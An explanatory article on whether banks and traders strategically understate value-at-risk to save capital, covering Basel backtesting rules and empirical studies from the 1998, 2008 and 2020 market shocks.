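# Strategic underreporting of risk by banks and traders near their limits

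## How banks measure trading risk and what understating it means

Strategic underreporting of risk means reporting less risk than one has reason to believe is there, in order to benefit from the lower number. A large bank holds many thousands of positions in bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives, and outsiders cannot measure their combined risk at reasonable cost. Since the late 1990s, supervisors have therefore let banks estimate it with their own statistical models, and have tied each bank's required capital to the result. Bank managers use the same kind of number to cap the risk each trading desk may take. A bank that is short of capital, or a desk that is close to its cap, stands to gain from a low estimate.

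Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, puts the trading portfolios of US banks at about $2 trillion in 2017, or 10% of their total assets, up from 2.5% in the early 1990s.

### Capital, limits and value-at-risk

Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses. In Sizova's example, a bank borrows $100 from one person and lends it to another. If the borrower defaults, the bank cannot repay its own lender and fails too, unless it has funds of its own to cover the loss. The bank invests its capital like any other funding, rather than holding it as idle cash. Banks generally prefer to fund themselves with debt, partly because of its tax treatment and partly because deposit insurance and the prospect of rescue make their debt cheap. Requiring more capital therefore raises a bank's costs, and when the requirement increases with risk, the bank has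 a reason to care how high its measured risk is.

Banks organise their trading into desks, each a group of traders who deal in one line of business, such as government bonds or currency options, under one manager. Banks usually summarise what a desk, or the whole bank, could lose with value-at-risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $100 million, it should lose more than $100 million on about 1 trading day in 100. VaR does not measure how large the losses on those days are, and they could be $101 million or $2 billion.

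A VaR limit caps a desk's measured VaR. A desk with a limit of $10 million and a measured VaR of $9 million has a limit utilisation of 90%, which leaves its traders little room for new positions. A stop-loss limit applies to money already lost. Once cumulative losses reach a set amount, the trader must close or cut positions, or seek approval to continue. A trader near a VaR limit gains from a lower estimate of future losses, while a trader near a stop-loss limit is tempted to take a large gamble in the hope of winning back past losses.

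For the bank as a whole, the number feeds into a capital requirement. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?*, a column by three finance academics, gives the formula in its simplest form:

market-risk capital = k × VaR

Here VaR is the bank's own estimate at 99% confidence over ten days, and k is the capital multiplier, which is at least 3. Every dollar the bank takes off its reported VaR lowers its required capital by at least three dollars.

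### The backtest of 1996

When internal models first entered the capital rules, the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out a check for understated risk. The Committee is the international body of bank supervisors whose standards national capital rules build on. The check compares each day's reported VaR with the following day's profit or loss, and a loss that exceeds the VaR counts as an exception. Every quarter the bank counts its exceptions over the most recent twelve months, about 250 trading days. An accurate 99% model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

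The capital charge is based on ten-day VaR, but the backtest uses one-day VaR because a busy trading bank changes its portfolio so much over ten days that the result would reflect new trades as well as the positions in the model. Even one-day results can be distorted, since trading within the day can cause losses that the model could not capture, and fee income can offset losses and hide a faulty model. The Committee urged banks to run the backtest twice, once with actual profits and once with the hypothetical profit on positions held unchanged overnight.

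Counting exceptions over 250 days cannot cleanly separate good models from bad ones. According to the Basel Committee, if days are independent, an accurate model will have five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years by chance, and a model that covers only 97% of days instead of 99% will have four or fewer in 12.8% of years. If profits are normally distributed, the 97% model understates risk by about a fifth, because the 97th percentile lies 1.88 standard deviations from the mean and the 99th lies 2.33.

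The Committee set three zones because no single cut-off kept both kinds of error low. Yellow begins at five exceptions, because an accurate model has five or fewer in just over 95% of years. Red begins at ten, because an accurate model has ten or fewer in 99.99% of years. The table gives the full schedule, the multipliers in the current Basel standard, and the chance of each result for an accurate model and for one with 97% coverage.

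| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, current standard | Chance if coverage is 99% | Chance if coverage is 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 2.7% | 13.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.3% | 14.0% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.1% | 11.6% |
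| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | under 0.1% | 22.1% |

In the yellow zone, the supervisor should presume that the higher multiplier applies unless the bank can show that its model is sound, for instance by tracing the exceptions to a burst of volatility that nearly every model would have missed. In the red zone, the higher multiplier is meant to apply automatically, with a narrow exemption for a sudden shift in markets that causes many exceptions at once. The supervisor may withdraw permission to use the model if its faults are severe.

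The Committee wanted each add-on to be roughly large enough to bring a deficient model back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days, for example, imply 98% coverage. Under a normal distribution the 99th percentile is about 1.14 times the 98th, so the multiplier of 3 has to rise by about 14%, or 0.40. The add-on thus restores the capital that an accurate model would have required, with some allowance for distributions in which extreme losses are more common, but it includes no further penalty.

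Later rules changed the risk measures to which the multiplier applies. In 2009, after heavy trading losses in the financial crisis, the Basel Committee added a charge based on VaR under stressed market conditions, along with other new charges. The current standard, set out in the capital calculation chapter of the Committee's *Internal models approach*, bases the main charge on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, calibrated to a period of stress. The base multiplier is 1.5, and the backtest can add up to 0.5. The add-on is half its earlier size, which Sizova describes as a halving of the additional requirement, but it is almost unchanged relative to the base. Eight exceptions raise the charge by 25% under both the old and new schedules, and ten raise it by a third.

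The backtest still uses one-day 99% VaR. The companion chapter on testing in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* renames the yellow zone amber and makes the exception count stricter. The bank must count exceptions against actual and hypothetical losses separately and use the larger total, and a day with missing data counts as an exception. Each desk must now also pass its own test. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year, or more than 30 at 97.5%, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with the regulators' standard formula instead of the internal model.

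National authorities have been slow to apply the new standard. The European Union has postponed the start date several times, most recently to 1 January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026). The European Commission expects Britain to introduce the internal-model part in 2028, and notes that the US proposal of March 2026 included no start date. The schedule from 3 to 4 is the relevant one for the historical evidence on bank reporting.

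### What counts as strategic underreporting

The definition requires that the reporter has reason to think the risk is higher than the reported number, and reports that number because it is low. Three other things can produce a low figure or a run of exceptions, but each lacks one of these two conditions or adds something to them.

Honest model errors occur without anyone preferring a lower risk figure. This is true of every cause on the Basel Committee's list of reasons for an exception that follows: an overseas office misreporting its positions, a computer dividing by 250 instead of 225, a model with too few maturity categories, correlations breaking down, and chance. Honest errors should also not cluster at particular times, such as the quarters after a bank's capital has fallen. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) base their study, *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, on this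 point. They acknowledge a weakness in the inference, since a crisis can reduce a bank's capital and make its model less accurate at the same time.

A bank can also lower its reported VaR by actually reducing its risk, which the rules are supposed to encourage. If it sells half of a risky portfolio, it should report roughly half the VaR. Its losses shrink as well, so exceptions should stay at about 1 day in 100. The rate should also stay the same if a bank takes on more risk and reports it. Outsiders can therefore use the frequency of exceptions, unlike the level of VaR, to judge how accurate a bank's reports are regardless of how much risk it has chosen.

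Fraud with hidden trades is harder to separate from strategic underreporting, because a trader who conceals a position also knows of risk that the report omits. But hidden trades make the record of positions wrong, so the bank's risk department may run a sound model on bad data and pass the result to the supervisor in good faith. Strategic underreporting can happen with every position on the books and every assumption open to inspection, and much of it may be lawful. Kweku Adoboli's trading, which cost UBS about $2.2 billion in 2011, was fraud because he hid his exposure with fictitious hedges. An auditor can find that sort of deception by matching trades against counterparties' confirmations, but will find nothing wrong with a volatility estimate at the low end of a reasonable range.

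### Four ways to look safer

Limit utilisation is measured risk divided by permitted risk, and a bank or trader can lower it in four ways without a lasting reduction in the underlying risk.

The bank can change the estimate while keeping its positions, by altering the volatilities, the correlations or the period of past data used in the model. Begley and colleagues single out volatility and correlation assumptions as areas where banks have wide discretion. If the estimate is too low, exceptions become more frequent, so the backtest is best suited to detecting this form of understatement.

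A bank can understate its risk by choosing positions whose danger the measure leaves out. A trade that earns a little on most days and loses a very large amount on 1 day in 200 may not change a 99% VaR at all, because the large loss is rarer than the 1% cutoff. The reported VaR is still calculated correctly. The number of exceptions (days when losses exceed VaR) can stay normal for years, but when one comes, the loss is very large.

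The third possibility is window dressing. Some requirements depend on the balance sheet at the end of a quarter or year, so a bank can shrink its exposures for the reporting date and rebuild them afterwards. The risk really is lower for those few days, and the reported figure misleads only because readers assume it also describes the rest of the period. Counting daily trading losses does not detect this.

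Finally, a desk can ask for a permanent increase in its limit, obtain a temporary exemption, or book a trade at another desk that has room under its own limit. A desk with a VaR of $9.5 million and a limit of $10 million is using 95% of its limit. Raising the limit to $12 million reduces that to 79%, with the same positions and the same model. Managers often have good reasons to raise a limit, such as growth in client business, but increases are suspect when they regularly come just before a breach.

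Only the first of these is a false report in the everyday sense. The others belong with it because they also give anyone relying on the figure a number well within the limit when the actual risk exceeds it. But they leave different traces, and evidence for one is weak evidence for another.

### A choice between two defensible models

Suppose a bank has two models for the same portfolio. One gives a VaR of $100 million and the other $80 million. Competent specialists would defend either model, and the bank adopts the one that gives $80 million.

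The model's documentation may not be enough to tell whether this is strategic underreporting. It does not meet the definition if the bank chose its method before it knew the two results, for a reason such as better data, and keeps using it when it gives the higher result. It clearly meets the definition if the bank's own tests already show that the model with the lower risk estimate produces too many exceptions.

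In the awkward case between these, the bank regards the two models as equally good and takes the lower figure because it saves capital. Someone who gives both models equal weight has no reason to believe $80 million over $100 million, and a fair central estimate would be about $90 million. The bank's choice meets the definition because it has reported less risk than its own evidence supports and has done so for that benefit, even though each model would pass review on its own.

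If a bank has two risk models that are both right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of $10 million, always reporting the lower estimate will understate its risk by $5.6 million on average. The bias comes from how the bank chooses between the models, since each is unbiased on its own. A useful test is whether the bank would have picked the same model if the higher number had brought the benefit.

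The current Basel standard restricts this kind of selection, at least in the separate model of default risk in the trading book. The Basel Committee forbids banks to choose default correlations opportunistically, using a high correlation where long and short positions offset each other and a low one where all positions are long. It also requires banks to rank their preferred sources for default probabilities and loss rates, to prevent the "cherry-picking of parameters". The ranking commits a bank to a source before it sees which one gives the smaller capital charge. Where no such rule applies, a supervisor can seldom prove the motive in a single case and has to look for a pattern, such as model changes that reduce the capital requirement far more often than they raise it.

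### What a 20% understatement saves and what it risks

Take a bank whose daily trading profits follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and whose true one-day 99% VaR is $100 million. It reports $80 million. If each day is independent of the last and equally volatile, ten-day VaR is √10, or about 3.16, times the one-day figure. In the green zone the charges under the 1996 schedule are:

truthful report: 3 × 3.16 × $100 million ≈ $949 million

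understated report: 3 × 3.16 × $80 million ≈ $759 million

The bank needs $190 million less capital from the day it files the lower number.

A bank that understates its VaR will later tend to have more exceptions, which are days when losses exceed the reported figure. A true VaR of $100 million implies a standard deviation of about $43 million, so a loss of the reported $80 million lies 1.86 standard deviations below the mean. Losses exceed that amount on about 3.1% of days. Over 250 days, the bank should expect 7.8 exceptions, compared with 2.5 if it had reported its true VaR.

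Eight exceptions put the bank well inside the yellow zone and raise its multiplier to 3.75. But the multiplier applies to the reported figure, which is still a fifth too low, and 3.75 × 0.8 = 3. The bank must now hold $949 million in capital, the same as a truthful bank in the green zone. This is close to what the Committee intended, since it set the add-ons to restore the proper charge. Leaving aside scrutiny and the possible loss of model approval, the typical outcome for this bank is therefore a year of reduced capital followed by the ordinary requirement.

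The number of exceptions will vary around its average. The next table shows what the bank would pay for each number of exceptions if it kept reporting $80 million. The probabilities assume that days are independent.

| Exceptions in the year | Multiplier | Capital charge on the understated VaR | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.00 | $759 million | 11% |
| 5 | 3.40 | $860 million | 10% |
| 6 | 3.50 | $885 million | 13% |
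| 7 | 3.65 | $923 million | 14% |
| 8 | 3.75 | $949 million | 14% |
| 9 | 3.85 | $974 million | 12% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | $1,012 million | 26% |

After the backtest, the understating bank's capital charge is still below $949 million in 47% of years and above it in 39%. Its average charge is about $928 million. The truthful bank could incur an add-on through bad luck, and its average charge would be about $964 million if the supervisor applied every add-on mechanically. On capital alone, the understating bank comes out ahead both before and after the backtest. It would be worse off if it began reporting its true $100 million, because with a multiplier of 3.75 its charge would be $1,186 million until the old exceptions dropped out of the twelve-month window.

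Assuming that profits are normally distributed probably makes detection look easier than it is. Trading losses tend to have fat tails, so extreme days are more common than a normal distribution implies. Under one standard fat-tailed distribution, Student's t with four degrees of freedom, a loss 80% as large as the 99th percentile loss falls at the 98th percentile. The same 20% understatement would then produce 5 expected exceptions a year, instead of 7.8 under a normal distribution. The Committee calculates that a model with 98% coverage has a 43.9% chance of finishing in the green zone.

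What remains to deter the bank is mostly the part that the schedule does not price: supervisors' questions, the expense of repairing the model, and the danger of losing it altogether. The whole trade-off fits in one line. Understating pays when

c₀ × S > p × (c₁ × F + R)

where S is the capital saved now, c₀ is what a dollar of capital costs the bank today, p is the probability of a penalty, F is the extra capital the bank must then hold, c₁ is the cost of a dollar of capital at that later date, and R covers scrutiny and the possible loss of approval. Begley and colleagues place the choice in the tradition of the economics of crime, in which an offender weighs a certain gain against an uncertain punishment.

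Scarcity of capital raises c₀. In an ordinary year, equity might cost the bank, say, 5 percentage points more than debt, so holding $190 million less of it saves under $10 million. After heavy losses, when investors will buy new shares only at a steep discount, the same $190 million may determine whether the bank has to sell shares, cut its dividend or reduce its positions in a falling market. Any penalty comes several quarters later. By then the bank may have rebuilt its capital from profits, or markets may have recovered enough to make new capital affordable, and c₁ will be well below c₀. A bank that fears its lenders will withdraw their money has a further reason to publish a low risk figure, whatever its capital requirement.

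The incentive to understate risk when capital is short weakens if managers expect the shortage to last, because the extra capital charge would then come due when capital was just as expensive. It also weakens as detection becomes more likely. Begley and colleagues therefore treat the link between low capital and understated risk as an empirical question.

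## Whether banks understate value-at-risk when capital is scarce

Begley and colleagues found that banks' value-at-risk (VaR) reports become less accurate when capital runs low. When a bank's equity had fallen well below its usual level, its trading losses exceeded its reported VaR far more often in the following quarter. But almost all of this evidence comes from the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when the banks that were losing capital may also have had the worst models. Studies of calmer years mostly find that banks reported more risk than they had.

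### Exceptions after a fall in equity

Begley and colleagues collected VaR figures and exception counts by hand from the filings of 41 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Sixteen commercial banks published enough detail at the 99% level, which gave 497 quarterly observations between 2002 and 2013. Banks had to report exceptions to their supervisors but could choose whether to publish them. Those that published them were about as large and as well capitalised as those that did not, but they traded more.

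A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate 99% VaR should produce an average of 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The sample average of 0.54 was close to this because too few exceptions in some periods offset too many in another. Banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013.

To see whether equity had anything to do with this, the researchers estimated an equation of the following form:

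exceptions next quarter = β × log(equity ÷ assets) + bank effect + quarter effect + controls + error

The bank effect is a separate constant for each bank, which absorbs lasting differences such as a weak risk department. The quarter effect absorbs anything that affected all banks alike in a given quarter. β then measures whether a bank had more exceptions than was normal for that bank and that quarter after its equity had dropped. The controls are the bank's size, its profitability and the volatility of the main markets. The researchers used book equity rather than the regulatory capital ratio because reported VaR enters that ratio, so understating VaR would raise it.

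One study found that one standard deviation less equity was associated with 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, an increase of more than twice the sample average. The result is statistically significant at the 1% level, or at the 3% level if each bank's errors are allowed to be correlated over time.

A fall of one standard deviation is large, though. On the logarithmic scale, it cuts the equity ratio by nearly 40%, for instance from 6.3% of assets to 3.9%. Much of the variation in the sample is between banks rather than within each bank over time, so few banks can have had a fall that large. The logarithm also gives extra weight to changes at low levels of equity, where the researchers expect the incentive to underreport to be strongest. When they used the plain ratio instead, a fall of one standard deviation was associated with only about 0.4 more exceptions, and the estimate was significant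 only at the 7% level.

Begley and colleagues convert their result into an understatement of roughly 20%. They start from the 0.63 exceptions of a truthful bank and add 1.28, the estimate from a version of the equation without the controls. That makes 1.91 exceptions in 63 days, or 3.03% of days. In a normal distribution, losses exceed 1.88 standard deviations on 3.03% of days, while a 99% VaR should lie at 2.33, so

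understatement = 1 − 1.88 ÷ 2.33 ≈ 19.3%

Using 1.17 extra exceptions gives an understatement of about 18%. The assumed distribution matters more. Under a fat-tailed Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, exceptions on 3.03% of days correspond to an understatement of about 31%.

The capital at stake was modest for most banks. In 2008 the sample banks' market-risk charge averaged $1.67 billion, or 4.1% of Tier 1 capital, the regulators' core measure of a bank's own funds. Cutting the charge by a fifth would have reduced required capital by about $330 million, or 0.8% of Tier 1 capital. At Credit Suisse, where the charge was 13.3% of Tier 1 capital, the same cut would have been worth 2.7%. These amounts are more significant relative to what a bank can add to its capital in a year, since the average charge equalled about half of annual dividends.

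### Why the study counts exceptions

Weakly capitalised banks may well take more risk, because their creditors or the government would bear part of the loss. As noted earlier, the frequency of exceptions does not depend on how much risk a bank takes, so counting them distinguishes misreporting from this risk-shifting.

Suppose a bank holds positions of size w, its model assumes a daily volatility of σ(model), and the true volatility is σ(actual). With normally distributed profits, the bank reports a VaR of 2.33 × w × σ(model), while its daily results have a standard deviation of w × σ(actual). The chance of an exception is then

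Φ(−2.33 × σ(model) ÷ σ(actual))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The size of the positions, w, has cancelled out.

The number of exceptions, or days when losses exceed value-at-risk, depends on the ratio of assumed to actual volatility, but it does not show why that ratio is wrong. A bank that deliberately lowers its volatility estimate by 19% will have exceptions on 3% of days, as will an honest bank whose model has missed a 24% rise in volatility.

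### The argument, premise by premise

The case for strategic underreporting needs five claims, and each is open to an objection.

1. *An accurate 99% VaR produces exceptions on 1 day in 100, however much risk the bank takes.* This is true by definition, but the recorded profits often include fees and commissions, which VaR leaves out, and this income pushes the count below 1%. A bank that enters a business it cannot model well will also have more exceptions without hiding anything. Begley and colleagues reply that the mix of interest-rate, currency, share and commodity risk at their banks stayed stable.

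2. *Exceptions increased after a bank's equity fell.* They did over the whole period. When the researchers left out the ten quarters from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the estimate with bank and quarter effects was almost exactly zero. The exceptions were also concentrated in a few banks. UBS, Deutsche Bank and Credit Suisse account for under a fifth of the observations and more than half of the exceptions.

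3. *Neither lasting differences in skill nor market-wide shocks explain the link.* Bank and quarter effects remove both. But a quarter effect removes only the part of a shock that all banks shared, and the collapse in mortgage securities hurt a bank that held many of them far more than one that mainly traded currencies.

4. *Banks' models did not deteriorate, for reasons unrelated to capital, just when equity was low.* In 2007–2009 they may have done exactly that, because large trading losses would both reduce a bank's equity and expose its model.

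5. *The incentive to save capital is therefore the explanation.* The researchers reach it by elimination, since they have no record of a bank choosing the lower of two numbers. The conclusion is only as good as the list of alternatives.

Most of the dispute is about whether model quality worsened independently of the incentive.

### How an honest model fails in a crisis

In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) studied the daily VaR and trading results that five large US banks gave the Federal Reserve. After June 2007, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three of the banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. Those two had several very large losses, but their VaR hardly responded. Three-quarters or more of the variation in the size of daily profits and losses occurred within a quarter, while most of the variation in VaR occurred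 over longer periods.

This slowness comes largely from how the banks calculated VaR. Three of the five used standard historical simulation, in which a bank calculates what its current positions would have gained or lost on each day of the past few years and sets its VaR from the worst 1% of the results. The banks' data covered about three years on average, so a few weeks of turmoil had little weight among hundreds of quiet days.

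The delay can be calculated for a simple case in which a bank uses 750 days of history, its profits are normally distributed, and their volatility suddenly doubles and stays at the new level. The true VaR doubles immediately.

| Time since volatility doubled | Rise in reported VaR | Days with an exception |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 0% | 12% |
| One quarter | 18% | 8.5% |
| One year | 62% | 3% |

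After a full year, the bank's VaR is still 19% too low and it has exceptions on 3% of days, even though it does not intend to mislead. Begley and colleagues derive the same figures for a bank with one standard deviation less equity.

Slow models alone cannot explain their result, because the quarter effect would absorb a delay common to all banks. The rival explanation works only if the delay was worse, or more costly, at the banks that were losing equity. The two worst performers in O'Brien and Szerszen's data show how much banks could differ. If a bank loses heavily for several quarters on positions that its model misjudges, its low equity at the start of one quarter will predict exceptions in the next.

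Begley and colleagues reply that banks update their models often, and that Bank of America, for example, moved from quarterly to weekly updates in early 2008. But the bank still used three years of history, and adding new days sooner does little to reduce the weight of the old ones. The researchers also dropped 2007 from the sample to give banks time to adapt, and the estimate barely changed. But the example above suggests that a year may not be long enough, and volatility rose again in 2008.

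A better reply to the concern that bad models explain the result is to control for exceptions in the previous quarter, which should be high if a bank's model is bad. This control reduced the effect of equity by about 25%, to roughly 0.86 exceptions, but the effect remained statistically significant. Persistently bad models therefore seem to explain part of the original result. They could explain more, because a single quarter's exceptions are a noisy measure of a model's quality, so controlling for them removes only some of the influence of bad models.

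The researchers also controlled for how closely each bank's share price followed the stock market and mortgage securities, and the result again held. Another test added an index of how much authority each bank's risk managers had in 2006. Banks with stronger risk management had fewer exceptions, but the link between equity and exceptions remained. This test could not include the bank effects because the index has only one value per bank.

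### The threshold between green and yellow

In their most ambitious answer to the bad-model explanation, Begley and colleagues use the step from the green to the yellow backtest zone, which occurs at the fifth exception in twelve months. A bank in the green zone has good reason to avoid the higher multiplier and scrutiny that come with yellow. A bank in the yellow zone already faces much of this, so it has less to lose by understating its risk. Model quality, however, should differ little between banks with three exceptions and banks with four.

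At the start of each quarter, the researchers counted each bank's exceptions over the previous three quarters. Because they rounded the expected number for the coming quarter up to one, they placed banks with up to three past exceptions in the green group and banks with four to eight in the yellow group. Green banks averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, and yellow banks averaged 2.38. Among banks with two to seven past exceptions, green banks averaged 0.50 and yellow banks 2.48, and the two groups were similar in size, profitability and equity.

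The gap is large, but the yellow group has only 24 observations, against 392 in the green group. Past exceptions are also evidence of a bad model. If a bank with four to eight exceptions in three quarters continues at the same rate, it will have between 1.3 and 2.7 in the next quarter. The observed 2.38 falls within that range, so a persistently bad model could explain the yellow group's average with no change in incentives.

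The choice of threshold is also doubtful. A bank with exactly four exceptions after three quarters will still be in the green zone at the end of the fourth if it has no more. If its VaR is accurate, the chance of that is 0.99^63, or 53%. Such a bank could lose a great deal from one more exception and should be among the most cautious, yet the test classifies it as having little left to lose.

In a more demanding test, low equity has a stronger effect in the yellow group than in the green, though the difference is significant only at the 6% level in the full sample. Among banks with two to seven past exceptions, the difference is larger and significant at the 4% level, but the researchers had 67 observations from which to estimate it along with separate effects for banks and quarters.

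They also moved the threshold to three, five and six past exceptions, where incentives should not change, and found no significant results. In the full sample, however, the estimates at these false thresholds have the same sign as the estimate at four and are about 60% as large. With so few yellow observations, the difference between them and the estimate at four could easily be due to chance. The threshold test therefore adds little to the case against bad models as the explanation.

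### Larger effects where there was more to gain

If banks understate VaR to save capital, they should do it more when the saving is larger or new capital is harder to raise. Begley and colleagues tested this in four ways. The table shows the increase in exceptions associated with one standard deviation less equity. The increase is measured in standard deviations of the exception count, each equal to 1.86 exceptions.

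| Comparison | Less to gain | More to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trading book small or large relative to equity in early 2006 | −0.13 | 1.50 |
| Share price in the previous quarter steady, or down at least 5% | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Stress in the banking system lower, or in the top quarter of the sample | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Other quarters, or the last quarter of 2008, after Lehman Brothers failed | 0.53 | 2.34 |

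The differences all have the predicted sign and are statistically significant. In the quarter after Lehman's failure, equity one standard deviation lower was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

Bad models would produce much the same table. Banks with large trading books had the most complicated positions to model, share prices fell at banks whose trading was going badly, and stress in the banking system coincided with jumps in volatility. The comparison by share price is the most helpful of the four, because investors should have marked down the banks that the crisis caught unprepared. Adding the share-price fall to the equation on its own left the effect of equity almost unchanged.

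Begley and colleagues also looked for signs of how a bank might lower its reported VaR. After a year of volatile markets, a bank that uses its discretion to keep VaR down will raise it less than a bank that follows a fixed rule. They found that reported VaR responded only about half as strongly to past stock-market volatility when a bank had one standard deviation less equity. The difference was significant at the 8% level with one year of past volatility and at the 4% level with two. Banks with less equity still reported higher VaR overall, so any understatement came from raising VaR too little.

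The researchers call this evidence suggestive. That seems right, because stock-market volatility is a rough guide for trading books whose largest risk was in interest rates. Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2019), in *Risk Modelling*, also link low or inaccurate VaR at distressed banks to particular modelling choices.

On balance, VaR was a poor guide to weakly capitalised banks' losses during the crisis, and a worse guide than it was at stronger banks. It is plausible, and consistent with every test, that some weak banks kept their VaR down to save capital, but models that adjusted slowly and uneven losses could have produced a large part of the pattern.

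### Overstated risk in ordinary years

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, were the first to compare banks' own daily VaR with their trading results. They studied six large US banks, mainly from January 1998 to March 2000. Four of the banks reported an average VaR between 1.6 and more than 3 times the loss they actually exceeded on 1 day in 100. Across all six banks, losses exceeded VaR on only 16 of about 3,640 days, and 14 of those days fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed. When losses did exceed VaR, they did so by more than two standard deviations on average at two of the banks.

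The pattern was more extreme in Canada. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks. An accurate 99% VaR would have produced 74. The paper put the overstatement at 19% to 79%, depending on the bank.

Before the crisis, the banks O'Brien and Szerszen studied reported VaR roughly twice as large as the loss they exceeded on 1 day in 100. The next table compares the main studies.

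| Study | Banks | Period | Days with an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkowitz and O'Brien | 6 US | 1998–2000 | 0.4% |
| Pérignon and colleagues | 6 Canadian | 1999–2005 | 0.03% |
| O'Brien and Szerszen | 4 US | early 2000s to mid-2007 | close to zero at most banks |
| O'Brien and Szerszen | 5 US | from June 2007 | 2.7% to 10% |
| Begley and colleagues | 16 US, Canadian and European | 2002–2006 | 0.1% |
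| Begley and colleagues | the same | 2007–2009 | 2.4% |
| Begley and colleagues | the same | 2010–2013 | 0.2% |

Several causes of this caution are not strategic. Some banks calculated a VaR for each part of the trading book and added the results, as if every part would have its worst day at the same time. Pérignon and colleagues also blame underestimated diversification and what they call extreme cautiousness.

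Fee income makes banks' value-at-risk estimates look more cautious than they are. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average daily profit from its results, the average exception rate rose to about 1%, although the rates at the three most cautious banks did not change. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models on profits that included fees and income from trading within the day, and that this can lead supervisors to accept a faulty model.

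The backtest encourages banks to be cautious because it penalises too many exceptions but never too few. Berkowitz and O'Brien observed that the three most cautious banks had the least modelling experience, which is consistent with banks adding a safety margin when they do not trust their models.

They then compared the banks' models with a much simpler GARCH model, which forecasts the next day's volatility from the size of recent profits and losses. Although it had no information about the bank's positions, it produced a lower VaR on average, with exceptions close to 1% of the time. In the turmoil of 1998, its VaR rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own figures changed by between −20% and +30%. O'Brien and Szerszen found the same contrast a decade later. The banks' VaR was already cautious on average and slow to respond to stress in 1998, well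 before an industry-wide shortage of capital could have been the cause.

### How both findings can be true

A bank can overstate its risk in most years and understate it under pressure. O'Brien and Szerszen found that, over their whole sample period, exception rates at all but one bank were statistically indistinguishable from 1%, because near-zero rates before the crisis offset high rates during it. Canadian banks seem to have followed a similar pattern. In their student project *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, Chen and Zheng used charts in annual reports to count 47 exceptions at five of these banks during the crisis, against 43 expected.

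One explanation for why a bank's VaR swings from too high to too low is that its model adjusts slowly. A long data window keeps VaR too high when markets calm down after a turbulent period, and too low when turbulence returns. Another explanation is that the bank responds to incentives, reporting cautiously until capital is so scarce that the saving from a lower VaR outweighs the added scrutiny from its supervisor. Both effects can occur at the same bank at once.

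Cautious models also make understatement hard to detect in normal times, which weakens one of the objections to Begley and colleagues. Suppose a bank's true VaR is $100 million and its cautious model gives $200 million. If the bank is short of capital and cuts the figure by a fifth, it reports $160 million. If profits are normally distributed, losses will exceed that on about 1 day in 10,000, too rarely for a backtest to detect the cut. Suppose the true VaR then rises to $250 million in a crisis, while the model, which adjusts slowly, gives $210 million. A bank that reports the model's figure will average 1.6 exceptions a quarter, compared with 3.7 for a bank that cuts it by a fifth.

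The same cut in reported value-at-risk is invisible in the calm period and obvious in the crisis. The lack of an effect outside 2007–2009 is therefore consistent both with honest reporting in those years and with banks trimming numbers that were already too high. Strictly, the bank that reports $160 million has not understated its risk, although it has given up part of its safety margin because it was short of capital.

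### The market shock of 2020

The Covid crisis brought another sudden rise in volatility, but it was a poor test of reporting under pressure because the largest firms' trading books were making profits, whereas in 2008 they had been using up capital. Modig, Inanoglu and Lynch (2025), in *Impact of the Volcker Rule on the Trading Revenue*, examined daily results and VaR at 21 of the largest trading firms in the first half of 2020. Together, the ten largest lost money on only three trading days and earned an average of $336 million a day, because clients traded more and paid wider margins.

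In those months, VaR explained only about 4% of the variation in what the previous day's positions gained or lost at the ten largest firms, and less than 1% at the others. Modig and colleagues did not examine whether accuracy depended on a firm's capital. They cite work by Abboud and others on how regulators kept exceptions during the crisis from raising capital requirements. That relief would have made the penalty for understating VaR smaller than in 2008, but a bank earning record trading profits also had less need to understate it.

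## How a bank lowers its reported risk through its model

For most of the time researchers have studied bank reporting, the capital rules required banks to estimate a ten-day loss at 99% confidence but let them choose much of the method. A bank had to validate its model and use at least one year of past data. It could choose its simulation method, use a longer history, and either estimate the ten-day loss directly or scale up a one-day figure. Each of these choices changes the bank's value-at-risk (VaR) even if its positions stay the same.

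### Historical or Monte Carlo simulation

Three of the five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied used historical simulation, which applies past market moves to the bank's current positions. With 250 days of data, two or three days determine the figure. The bank does not have to assume a shape for the distribution, but the simulation cannot include a combination of market moves that never occurred in the window.

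In Monte Carlo simulation, analysts use past data to estimate how volatile each market is and how closely the markets move together. They then generate thousands of random scenarios that fit those estimates and revalue the portfolio in each one. The method covers a wider range of events and handles options better, since an option's value does not change in proportion to the price of the underlying asset. It also takes more computing power and requires analysts to choose more inputs.

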